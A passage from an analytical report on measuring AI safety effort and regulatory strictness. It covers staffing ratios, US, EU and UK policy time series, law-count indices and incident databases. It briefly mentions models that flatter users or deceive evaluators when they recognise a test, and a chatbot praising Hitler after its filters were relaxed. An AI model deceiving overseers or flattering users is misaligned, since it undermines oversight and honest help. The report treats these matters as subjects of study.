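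Measured capability has the closest connection to danger, but in the table, adequacy falls by 75% or rises by 60% depending on the scale used to measure the same improvement. Real measurements can be just as uncertain, since METR's two estimates of task length for GPT-5.6 Sol differed about 25-fold. Danger may also rise in steps. A model that falls just short of helping someone build a biological weapon needs few safeguards against that use, but may need many after a slight improvement.

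A researcher can report the result using several stand-ins. If adequacy falls whichever one is used, the conclusion doesn't depend on which is best. The results differ here, so the staffing figures aren't enough to determine whether safety effort has kept up.

### When safety work becomes more productive

All these ratios treat one person's year as a fixed amount of safety work, but AI tools may let each researcher do much more. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reported that AI agents working as researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable alignment failures in small models, including deception and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily). The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

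Gains like these could reverse the conclusion of the staffing example. If each safety researcher became four times as productive, the 200 people in the second year could do as much as 800 in the first. Safety effort would have risen eightfold while the company grew fourfold, so adequacy would double by that measure even though the safety share had halved.

It is unclear how far the study supports this. The agents worked on failures that researchers could already measure, so the agents could try many methods and see which ones lowered the score. Much of the worry about advanced models concerns failures that nobody can yet measure reliably, including deception by a model that recognises that it is being tested. Methods that work on small models may also fail on the largest ones.

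Researchers who make models more capable can use the same agents. If the agents speed up both kinds of work equally, safety staff will get more done each year, but they will also face more capable models sooner. Safety work will become more adequate only if it speeds up more than the capability work it has to keep up with. Either could speed up more, because agents make the fastest progress on problems where success is easy to score, which include some safety problems and many capability problems.

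Automation also makes headcount a poorer measure of effort and compute a better one. Agents need chips to run on, and a small team with many agents may do more than a large team with few. Too little compute can also make a team less productive. The Superalignment team published an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said a shortage of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. A count of the team's 25 members would have overstated how much safety research OpenAI could do.

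## Government policy reversals coded as a time series

Governments publish and date most of their decisions, while companies rarely publish how many people work on safety. A researcher can list every order, law and agreement, judge whether each raised or lowered the required level of precaution, and plot the running total. Because there are so few events, a small change in the coding rules can turn a rise into a fall.

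### The number of rules and their intensity

Political scientists who study cuts to welfare and environmental protection call the weakening of existing policy "policy dismantling". Michael Bauer and Christoph Knill set out a framework for measuring it in the collection *Dismantling Public Policy* (2012). A government can reduce the number of its policies or the instruments that carry them out, such as taxes, bans and reporting duties. It can also keep them all but lower their intensity, which covers how strict they are, whom they apply to and how well officials enforce them. For example, a country that keeps its ten pollution limits but doubles the amount each one allows provides much less protection with the same number of rules.

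MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) found that most of the AI laws US states enacted that year dealt narrowly with specific harms, and only 26 contained broad mandates for the private sector. A chart of the number of state AI laws would therefore mostly show the narrow ones.

Bauer and Knill also classify dismantling by whether the government actively decides on it and whether it wants the public to notice. An open repeal is active and visible. A government can also shift a decision to another body, announce cuts that have little effect, or let a policy decay by doing nothing. A series built from published decisions will include open repeals but miss decay. For example, California's SB 53 covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, the law will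 cover fewer of them even if no one amends it.

### From an event to a number

An event in the time series is an official act that changes what a government requires or asks of AI developers. Acts that make the same change count as one event. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and soon afterwards signed another order about removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Coding the two separately would double the measured size of the reversal.

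Most events have three dates, because governments announce a measure, adopt it, and then bring it into force, sometimes years later. California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, but developers had no duties under it until January 2026. The date a measure takes effect is the right one for measuring how much protection exists. The date of announcement or adoption is better for studying motives, because politicians were responding to the pressures of that time.

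The coder then records the direction of the change and how strong it is. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), which compares AI rules in five jurisdictions, uses eleven metrics, including adoption status, reach, enforcement and sanctions. The illustrative scale below uses three:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bindingness | Asks nothing of developers | Voluntary request or agreement | Voluntary way to comply with a law | Legal duty |
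| Scope | – | One kind of precaution | Several kinds | Nearly all kinds |
| Enforcement | None | Legal powers, no set penalty | Set penalties | Power to block a model |

score = direction × bindingness × (scope + enforcement)

Direction is +1 for tightening and −1 for loosening. Multiplying by bindingness gives any speech a score of zero, however sweeping it is. A repeal gets the score of whatever it removed, with the sign reversed, so adopting and later repealing a rule leaves the total unchanged.

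### The United States from 2023 to 2026

The US series begins with Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and which lasted less than fifteen months. Much of the order instructed federal agencies, but it also required developers of the largest models to report on the computing power they used. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* counts the order as regulation because of this requirement.

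The federal government then turned to state laws. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. In December, Trump signed an order that, according to K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws and refer them to a new litigation task force at the Justice Department. The task force started work in January 2026, but other key parts of the plan had stalled by late May. SB 53 remains in force, though AI Law Wiki (2026) lists it among the laws the task force was assessing.

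In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) review their models before release, according to techyes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. On 2 June Trump signed an order that invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to their most capable models. The order does not require licensing or testing or give the government a veto, and developers still decide when to release their models, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*.

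The latest entry is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a one-page voluntary pact between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord calls for internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by independent board committees. Companies had already adopted several of these practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*), so it probably changed less than its text suggests.

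The table codes these events under two rules. The first gives every event one point. The second uses the formula above.

| In force | Event | Equal weights | Weighted by strength | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | +1 | 3 × (1 + 1) = +6 | Revoked |
| 2024 | Testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | +1 | 1 × (1 + 0) = +1 | Voluntary |
| Jan 2025 | Revocation of Order 14110 | −1 | −6 | Stands |
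| Dec 2025 | Order against state AI laws | −1 | 0 | Stands, partly carried out |
| Jan 2026 | California's SB 53 | +1 | 3 × (2 + 2) = +12 | In force |
| May 2026 | Testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI | +1 | 1 × (1 + 0) = +1 | Voluntary |
| Jun 2026 | Early-access order | +1 | 1 × (1 + 0) = +1 | Voluntary |
| Sep 2026 | White House accord | +1 | 1 × (2 + 0) = +2 | Voluntary |

The December 2025 order scores zero under the second rule because it gave instructions to federal officials and has not removed any duty on frontier developers. Adding up the scores gives the level at the end of each year, except that 2026 uses the level on 5 December. The slope comes from a straight line fitted to the four levels.

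| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Slope per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal only, equal weights | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | +0.4 |
| Federal only, weighted by strength | 6 | 7 | 1 | 5 | −0.9 |
| With California, equal weights | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | +0.7 |
| With California, weighted by strength | 6 | 7 | 1 | 17 | +2.7 |

Federal policy became stricter if every event counts equally, but looser if events are weighted by strength. The federal government replaced one legal duty with several voluntary arrangements, so the result depends on how much more a legal duty counts than a voluntary arrangement, which the scale sets at three times. The slope would be zero at about 1.9 times, and anyone who thinks a legal duty should count for more than that should conclude that federal standards fell. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* takes the strictest position and counts only binding instruments. By that measure,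 the federal level rose in 2023, returned to zero in January 2025 and has stayed there.

Adding California makes both slopes positive. But SB 53 supplies 12 of the 17 points, so a single court ruling against it would return the weighted level to 5. A full series would also include the frontier AI laws that New York and Illinois have enacted, which would raise the total as they took effect.

The accord is the most doubtful entry because it is as much a promise by companies as a government policy. Without it, the federal slope falls from +0.4 to +0.1 under equal weights, and the weighted slope falls from −0.9 to −1.5. The starting year matters even more. Every row rises if the series starts at the end of 2025, when federal policy was at its loosest.

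### Why security measures need their own column

Several of the recent federal measures are mainly about national security. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, describes CAISI's agreements as focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The June order, which concerns cyberattacks, created a voluntary clearinghouse in which the Treasury, other agencies and AI companies find and fix software flaws. It also directed prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

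These measures make models safer in some respects, and company frameworks cover many of the same dangers. But a government can want to know which models are good at hacking without caring whether a company can control its own models. Because a single total hides that difference, the next table splits the weighted federal series into a security column, which contains the testing agreements and the June order, and a general column, which contains everything else.

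| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Security | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Over these three years, general safety fell and has only partly recovered, through the accord, while security rose from nothing. Someone could therefore defend the claim that "the US abandoned AI safety" using the general safety column, or that "the US is becoming stricter about AI" using the security column.

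Some security measures don't belong on the scale. Six days after the June order, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a directive telling security agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries. Faster adoption might add risk and better protection should reduce it, but the coder should list the memo with a score of zero because its main instructions are to the government itself.

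National security agencies use classified tests and thresholds to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Davis Wright Tremaine notes that this gives the government some discretion to widen or narrow its reviews without public notice. Such a change would be like a company silently revising its framework, and outsiders would have no earlier text to compare.

Practice may also be stricter than the text, at least when officials have influence over a company that the text doesn't give them. Davis Wright Tremaine asks whether officials could use early access to impose "soft mandates" on companies. The government's request for a limited first launch of GPT-5.6 may be an example, since the order gives it no power to require one. In the labour studies, by contrast, practice was often worse than the law.

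### Drafts that never became policy

Trump had been due to sign an earlier version of the June order on 21 May, with technology executives present, but cancelled the event. Davis Wright Tremaine found only one substantive difference between the versions, a cut in early access from 90 days to 30.

The order is a small tightening compared with the policy it replaced, because no executive order before June contained such a request. It is a loosening by two thirds only compared with the draft, whose 90 days never applied to anyone. A series of standards should compare each policy with the one it replaced, because otherwise a government could create a "reversal" by circulating an ambitious draft and then adopting a moderate one.

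The size of the retreat is also uncertain. According to the techyes page, which cites The New York Times, the draft's window was 14 to 90 days before release. If so, a company that shared its model 14 days ahead would have complied with either version. Both figures are also maximums for a voluntary period, so a company could comply with the final order by sharing its model one day ahead or not at all.

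A separate column for drafts is still worth keeping, because drafts are good evidence of motive. Trump told reporters that the US was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", Fortune (2026) reported. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* attributes the postponement to industry's concerns about overregulation. This evidence shows more directly than most statistics on regulation could that competition made a safety measure weaker than it would otherwise have been. It does not show a race to the bottom, because companies were still asked to do more under the final measure than before.

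Bills should be coded the same way. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would create a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and similarly override state laws. If Congress passed either bill, the coder would enter a plus for the new federal duties and a minus for each state law it displaced. A federal law no stricter than SB 53 would leave Californians about as well protected as before and protect people in most other states better, but it would prevent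 any state from going further.

Neither draft had become law by December 2026. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Londono expects members to want stricter rules (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026), though a bill would have to survive a presidential veto. The prospect of stricter rules may already be affecting voluntary measures. The law firm WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Voluntary commitments could therefore become rarer as binding rules become more likely.

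### Delay and repeal in the European Union

The EU's record raises the same problem of drafts, and a harder one about delays.

| Event | Date | Code | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | In force Aug 2024 | +1 | Applies in stages |
| AI liability directive withdrawn | Early 2025 | 0 | Never adopted |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Jul 2025 | +1 | Voluntary, in use |
| Digital omnibus: high-risk duties postponed | Jul 2026 | −1 | Start in Dec 2027 and Aug 2028 |
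| Digital omnibus: new prohibitions | Jul 2026 | +1 | Apply since 2 Dec 2026 |
| Digital omnibus: larger enforcement role for the AI Office | Jul 2026 | +1 | In force |

The liability directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. Its withdrawal scores zero, like the 90-day draft, because it removed no duty that companies already had to meet. Commentators often cite the withdrawal as a sign that Europe is retreating, and they may be right.

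The digital omnibus, a law that amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the Act's rules for high-risk uses were due to apply. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these uses. The omnibus postponed the duties for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products will start in August 2028. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the extra time will let the EU's standards committee publish the technical standards that companies need in order to comply.

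A repeal removes a duty for good, whereas a delay removes it for a period. One way to put the two on the same scale is to multiply the strength of the duty by the time lost:

protection lost = strength of the duty × months without it

The EU delayed the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months. A repeal would have removed 120 months of duties over a ten-year horizon, so the delay counts as about 13% of a repeal in the series. This assumes the EU keeps to the new date. If it postpones the duties again, the coder can add the extra months.

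The choice of date also determines whether the delay is visible. A series dated by adoption shows EU policy loosening in July 2026. If the series instead uses the dates rules take effect, it shows no drop, because the postponed duties had never applied. It stays level in August, when it would otherwise have risen. A researcher who uses effective dates should therefore plot the original timetable next to the actual one and measure the gap.

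Recent entries in any such series are provisional, as Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems shows. The state passed the law in 2024, and it was due to take effect in June 2026. xAI sued on 9 April. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts that the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, the state's attorney general agreed that day to pause enforcement, and a court blocked the law three days after that. Legislators then advanced a replacement that, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), dropped compulsory bias audits and disclosure and moved the start to January 2027. In August, Proskauer noted, the attorney general proposed rules to "clarify and implement" the Colorado AI Act. A coder would have recorded a delay in April, a repeal in June and, by August, a narrower law on its way into force. Because the law concerns fairness in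 decisions such as hiring, it belongs in a series on AI regulation in general, not one on frontier safety.

That last distinction changes the result for Europe as well, since a series restricted to frontier models would show no loosening there. The postponed duties are in the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, while the duties on general-purpose models, which the Code of Practice supports, are in another chapter.

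The omnibus also both loosens and tightens the rules. It prohibits AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it expands the AI Office's role in enforcement. The EU total is 3 if the coder scores each provision separately, as the table does, but 1 if the coder treats the omnibus as a single loosening. Also counting the withdrawn directive as a loss would reduce that second total to zero. Scoring provisions separately better represents laws that mix concessions with new duties, but it gives long laws more influence than short ones, so the coder should choose a rule before starting.

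### Rhetoric and rules

*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), published on Lawfare in August, points out that the word "safety" did not appear in the G7 leaders' statement on AI that year. In 2023 the G7 had produced a detailed code of conduct for AI developers, with guidance on testing for biological threats and on cybersecurity. Kraus found a similar change of tone at the Paris AI summit, the Munich Security Conference and NATO.

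This is good evidence that leaders' priorities changed, but not that they changed any rule, because the 2025 statement did not withdraw the 2023 code, which was voluntary anyway. Statements need a separate series from rule changes. For that series, a researcher might count the sentences about risks and the sentences about benefits in each G7 text. Comparing the two series would show whether a change of tone usually comes before a change in the rules.

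So far the connection looks loose. France proposed that the AI Act should cover general-purpose models, then argued eighteen months later, in late 2023, that companies should regulate themselves. Kraus links the change to the rise of the French AI company Mistral, where a co-founder warned that the Act could "kill" the company. The Act still covered general-purpose models. The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute as CAISI in 2025 and gave it the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. A year later, CAISI was signing new testing agreements. Lau and colleagues reported that Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September 2026, the same month as the White House accord.

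A change of name can accompany a real change of scope. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", although it had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. The new name should be coded as zero, but dropping bias counts as a loosening in a series that covers bias. It would not count in a series about catastrophic risks, and in autumn 2026 the institute was still testing frontier models before their release.

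The UK series is otherwise short because the government has relied on guidance. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* places the UK's approach at the opposite end of the spectrum from the AI Act because it contains no legally binding requirements. Kraus described ministers as still delaying AI legislation in mid-2025 while publishing a plan for AI's opportunities. In a series that counts only binding rules, the UK's score was zero throughout that period, so it could not fall. The institute's tests are the part of British policy that could weaken most easily. A cut to them might show up in the institute's budget or in the number of models it examines, without any announcement for a coder to record.

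## Indices of how strict AI rules are across jurisdictions

Coding each government's decisions by hand is slow, so anyone comparing many countries will probably use an existing index. Several indices now count or score each country's AI rules, but none can yet show whether those rules have become looser. Counts of laws cannot record when rules are loosened, and the scored frameworks published in 2026 each describe a single date.

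### Counting laws

The best-known count of AI laws comes from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. For the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, researchers searched the legislative databases of 116 countries and territories for laws containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the local language. They found 204 that national legislatures had passed between 2016 and 2024.

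Each law counts once, whatever it does. The examples for 2024 include a Latvian law that makes political advertisers disclose AI-generated content, a Belgian decree that set up an advisory committee, and a French law that lets a media regulator use AI to detect piracy. Of these, only the Latvian law restricts anyone's use of AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly lists Japan's law to promote AI research and use next to a US law that makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent. Few of these laws concern frontier models. California's SB 53, which does, was one of 20 AI laws the state enacted in 2025 and one of 150 across all US states.

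People often plot the count cumulatively:

total this year = total last year + laws passed this year

The last term can't be negative, so the total can't go down. Even a law that weakens an earlier one adds to the total if its text mentions AI. The 2025 edition leaves out laws that had since been repealed, but this doesn't make the total fall either. If a country passes a law in 2018 and repeals it in 2024, a chart made before the repeal includes the law from 2018 onwards, and a chart made afterwards doesn't include it in any year, so neither shows a drop in 2024. The number of laws passed per year can fall, as it did after the peak in 2022, but this means only that legislatures added new laws more slowly.

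Totals can still drop from one edition to the next because the method changes. The 2026 edition covers only the G20 and uses a different data source.

| | Laws from 2016–24, 2025 edition | Laws from 2016–25, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 25 |
| Russia | 20 | 5 |
| South Korea | 13 | 17 |
| Italy | 10 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 |
| France | 9 | 10 |
| China | 4 | 1 |
| Japan | 4 | 10 |
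| **All countries covered** | 204 | 96 |

Five of the eight countries have fewer laws in the newer edition, although it covers an extra year. Our World in Data charted both editions under titles that differ only in the final year: *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025) and *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026). Anyone who compared the charts without reading the notes could conclude that governments had repealed half their AI laws. The count for US states is more consistent between editions. California's total rose from 42 to 62, which matches the 20 laws it enacted in 2025.

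A count of laws passed by legislatures also leaves out binding rules issued by regulators. China's total is one, which excludes its regulators' rules on matters such as labelling AI-generated content. The 2025 edition covers only national legislatures, so it leaves out the EU's AI Act too.

Stanford HAI also counts AI-related US federal regulations, including executive orders. The number rose from 25 in 2023 to 59 in 2024, then barely changed in 2025, at 58, even though Trump revoked Biden's main AI order that year. The 2025 count includes the order that replaced Biden's, the December order against state AI laws, and an export rule that the government rescinded in May. The count alone therefore does not show that policy changed direction.

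### Three frameworks from 2026

Three projects published in 2026 examine the content of AI rules. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026), from a China-based organisation with contributors in several countries, assesses how ready governments are to manage the risks of frontier AI. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to score everything a government has adopted on AI, rather than just one prominent law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studies places that have no frontier developer but still influence how companies sell and use the models.

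| | World Internet Conference | Prabhakar and colleagues | Schwab and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A country's arrangements on each of 22 indicators | A jurisdiction's full set of official policies | A single provision |
| Scoring rule | Yes-or-no facts determine one of five tiers, from S (highest) to D | Ordered levels for each criterion, each tied to a provision | No overall score; provisions sorted by subject and legal force, with absences recorded |
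| Coverage | 24 countries | China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU | 20 jurisdictions, including the EU but not the US or China |
| Rules as of | 31 August 2026 | 15 August 2026 | 30 July 2026 |

The World Internet Conference plans an annual series of reports, but its 2026 report contains no scores for earlier years, so it cannot show change over time. Countries reached the top two tiers, S and A, in 51% of assessments of their institutions and organisation, but in 27% of assessments of accountability. Sixteen of the 24 countries reached these tiers for setting technical standards, six for incident reporting and five for control over the deployment of AI systems. Governments seem to have set up bodies and standards more often than they have gained working powers over particular systems.

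### How facts become tiers

The World Internet Conference publishes its scoring rules in full, so it is possible to work out which changes in the law would alter a country's tier. The indicator for laws uses ten yes-or-no facts:

| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | A general AI law with legal duties, mandatory duties for general-purpose or frontier models, rules on AI-generated content, a national strategy, ethical principles, and a penalty, ban or other decision on a specific AI product |
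| A | Any one of six kinds of AI rule, plus a decision, investigation or regulatory meeting about a specific product |
| B | Any one of the six kinds of rule |
| C | A national strategy and ethical principles |
| D | Anything less |

The six kinds of rule include a bill still before the legislature and a law that promotes AI without imposing duties. Japan's law may be of the second kind, since Prabhakar and colleagues describe it as relying on guidance, requests for information and public disclosure instead of penalties for companies. Because pending bills count, a country with one pending bill and one investigation gets an A, while a country with binding duties on frontier developers gets a B if its officials haven't yet taken up a case. As a measure of strictness, this puts the two countries in the wrong order, though it may be a reasonable way to grade preparedness.

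A country's tier can in principle fall. A country that repealed its duties on frontier models would drop from S to A. It could then repeal most of its other AI rules and stay at A, as long as it kept one rule of any kind. It could also cut its fines by 90%, or exempt most developers from a duty, without changing any of the yes-or-no answers.

The indicator for legal duties has a similar problem. It covers five groups: developers, providers, organisations that deploy AI, end users and regulators. A country reaches tier B if its laws set out duties for any three of them. Duties for end users count as much as duties for developers, so a country can reach B even if its laws set out no duties for the companies that build the models.

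The World Internet Conference looks for evidence of enforcement, so its index is more informative than a study of legal texts alone. For example, a country can reach the top two tiers for deployment control only if its authorities have started to suspend, withdraw or restrict an AI system since the start of 2024. If later editions keep that start date, a single action in 2024 will count permanently, and a country could stop enforcing its rules without losing its tier. A moving window, such as the previous two years, would let the score fall.

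### Rules on paper, readiness and weights

Prabhakar and colleagues state that their framework evaluates what policies provide on paper and does not estimate how well governments enforce them. This seriously limits its use for detecting a decline in standards, because laws were a poor guide to practice in the labour studies.

Written rules can cover a subject without imposing a binding duty. Schwab and colleagues searched 20 jurisdictions for provisions on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these four areas, and eleven had some in all four. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU placed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. Most of these jurisdictions would therefore score near the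 top of an index based on coverage, but nearly all would score near the bottom of one based on binding duties for developers.

Some of the World Internet Conference's indicators measure readiness rather than strictness, such as training for civil servants, public education about AI and hosting international summits. These may help a government regulate well, but they don't require developers to do anything. A combined score might not change if a government repealed its AI law in the same year that it trained thousands of officials. One indicator also depends partly on whether a country's companies have signed safety commitments or published transparency reports, so a country's tier could fall because of what its companies did, even if the law stayed the same.

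The two scoring projects limit this problem in different ways. The World Internet Conference does not add its indicators into country scores. Prabhakar and colleagues assess public benefit and responsible innovation separately, record legal force separately, and give no credit for greater computing power or a larger economy. Their criteria still cover both how well policies address serious risks and whether institutions can carry out those policies, so results for individual criteria are more useful than a total for studying strictness.

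Any summary figure also depends on weights, even if nobody chose them deliberately. The 51% for institutions gives equal weight to four indicators: laws, coordination between agencies, resources and standard-setting. Leaving out standard-setting, where countries did best, would lower the figure to about 46%. Summary figures also depend on which countries are included. The World Internet Conference counts EU regulations towards the scores of France, Germany and Italy, so one EU amendment could lower the scores of three of its 24 countries at once and look like a wider trend.

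### Testing an index against what it claims to measure

An index can be clearly defined and still not measure what people use it to show. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues, 2026) tested this for an index of hiring, and the same tests would work for an index of regulation.

The hiring index, published by the OECD's AI observatory, compares growth in the hiring of people with AI skills (A) with growth in all hiring (B):

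index = growth in A − growth in B

The index rises by about the same amount whether AI hiring grows by 5% while total hiring stays level or AI hiring stays level while total hiring falls by 5%. The observatory publishes only the difference, so outsiders can't tell which happened. A rise therefore doesn't show that AI is replacing other workers, though some people read it that way.

Bertamini and colleagues showed algebraically that comparing this index with employment mixes three things: any effect of AI hiring on employment, the tendency of AI hiring to rise and fall with hiring in general, and outside shocks that affect both AI hiring and employment. The estimate could be positive or negative even if AI hiring had no effect on employment. Publishing total hiring figures would remove the second influence but not the third.

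They also found that across European countries, a one-standard-deviation rise in the index went with employment growth about half a percentage point lower. But two or three countries supplied most of the evidence, so the main panel of 24 countries had the statistical weight of about 2.3. With that panel, an effect would have to be about 4.5 times as large as the estimated effect to be detected reliably. An index of AI rules for eight jurisdictions would be at least as exposed to this problem.

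Bertamini and colleagues' clearest example comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two AI models, because the site publishes the underlying counts. Between June and August 2024, the share of comparisons that involved Anthropic's Claude models fell from 34.6% to 16.4%, mainly because fourteen new models had joined the site. Claude's win rate hardly changed once Bertamini and colleagues held both the opponents and the mix of Claude models fixed, so the smaller share was not a sign of a collapse in quality.

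Schwab and colleagues found that 22% of provisions were in binding law. This figure is also a share, so it could mislead in the same way if researchers tracked it over time. Suppose a group of countries has 100 provisions, 22 of them binding, and then adds 100 voluntary provisions. The binding share halves to 11%, although no country has removed a duty. Publishing the counts of binding and voluntary provisions each year would prevent this mistake.

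An index of strictness can also be tested against events whose effect on strictness is already known. A US index should fall in January 2025, when Biden's order and its reporting duty ended, and a UK index shouldn't change just because the AI Safety Institute was renamed. Stanford HAI's count of federal regulations fails the US test, since it changed by only one. Bertamini and colleagues' policy score, which they built as a control variable, would also miss a loosening. It gives a country one point for a national AI strategy, one for a major update to that strategy and one for having the EU's AI Act in force, so the EU's decision to postpone the duties on high-risk systems would not lower it.

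### What a usable index would need

A usable index would describe the rules in force on the same date each year, with repealed and expired rules taken out. The OECD's environmental index can fall because it scores the strictness of policies instead of counting how many a country has ever adopted. For frontier AI, at least four components need separate scores:

| Component | Possible measure | What would lower it |
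|---|---|---|
| Scope | Share of current frontier models that the rules cover | A new exemption, or dangerous models that need less computation than the legal threshold |
| Obligation | 0 for no duty, 1 for publishing information, 2 for testing, 3 for outside testing, 4 for holding back a model above a set risk limit | A repeal, or a duty that becomes voluntary |
| Enforcement | Share of covered developers that officials inspected in the past two years | Fewer inspections |
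| Penalty | Maximum fine as a share of a typical developer's annual revenue | A lower fine, or a fixed fine that becomes small as companies grow |

Counting inspections avoids the ambiguity of counting fines. Measuring fines against revenue matters because SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, but 0.005% for one that takes in $20 billion.

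The next table applies these measures to an imaginary country and compares them with a cumulative law count:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Obligation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Enforcement | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Penalty | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Cumulative law count | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The country's AI rules cover fewer of the most capable models than before, officials inspect fewer developers, and fines matter less to developers. A count of its AI laws still shows regulation increasing every year.

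If readers want a single number, the researcher can put each component on a fixed scale from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average:

index = w₁ × scope + w₂ × obligation + w₃ × enforcement + w₄ × penalty

In this example, three components fall and none rises, so the index falls with any positive weights, and the choice of weights affects only the size of the fall. When some components rise and others fall, the direction of the index can depend on the weights, and the researcher should report which weights would reverse it.

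The same coders should score every year under the same rubric. Laws are easier to score this way than companies' conduct, because legislatures publish dated texts. Researchers could start now by scoring the rules in force on 31 August of each year since 2023. Enforcement records from earlier years may be harder to find, so coders need a separate code for "unknown". The World Internet Conference records a "No" when its researchers find no evidence. Applying that rule to past years could make better record-keeping look like stricter enforcement.

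The index should count the EU once and score the US federal government separately from the states, so that a new state law can't hide looser federal rules. Voluntary arrangements should have a separate series.

Schwab and colleagues' dataset may be the best starting point because it identifies individual provisions, shows where there are none, and comes in dated snapshots. But researchers would have to add the US and China, where companies build most of the leading models, and record when each provision took effect and ended. They would need those dates because Schwab and colleagues are still revising the dataset, so a provision could disappear between snapshots because of either a repeal or a correction to the data.

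## Incidents, model behaviour and the strength of safeguards

Laws, budgets and weeks of testing are worth having only if they make harm less likely, so another approach is to measure the harm directly. A company can't improve its results on these outcome indicators just by publishing a longer policy, and its results don't get worse if it finds a cheaper way to prevent the same failures. But outcomes depend on much besides a developer's precautions, as they did with air pollution. The catastrophes that safety frameworks are mainly meant to prevent also haven't happened, so researchers instead count smaller incidents, test how models behave and measure how hard it is to defeat their safeguards.

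### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, is an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Stanford HAI reports 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The yearly total was under 100 until 2022. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which automatically collects cases from news in many languages, recorded 435 in January 2026. Its six-month average of 326 a month equals about 3,900 a year, more than ten times the AI Incident Database's 2025 total. Human editors check each submission to the AI Incident Database, which makes its records more reliable, but it adds cases slowly and over-represents English-language media and well-known events.

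Many of these incidents reveal little about frontier developers' precautions. Stanford HAI's examples for 2025 include scammers who impersonated the Chinese actor Jin Dong with deepfake videos, and fake websites that copied a bankrupt fabric retailer. A much more relevant example is from July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler shortly after an update that relaxed its safety filters. The yearly total gives all these incidents equal weight.

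The number of reported incidents is the product of three things:

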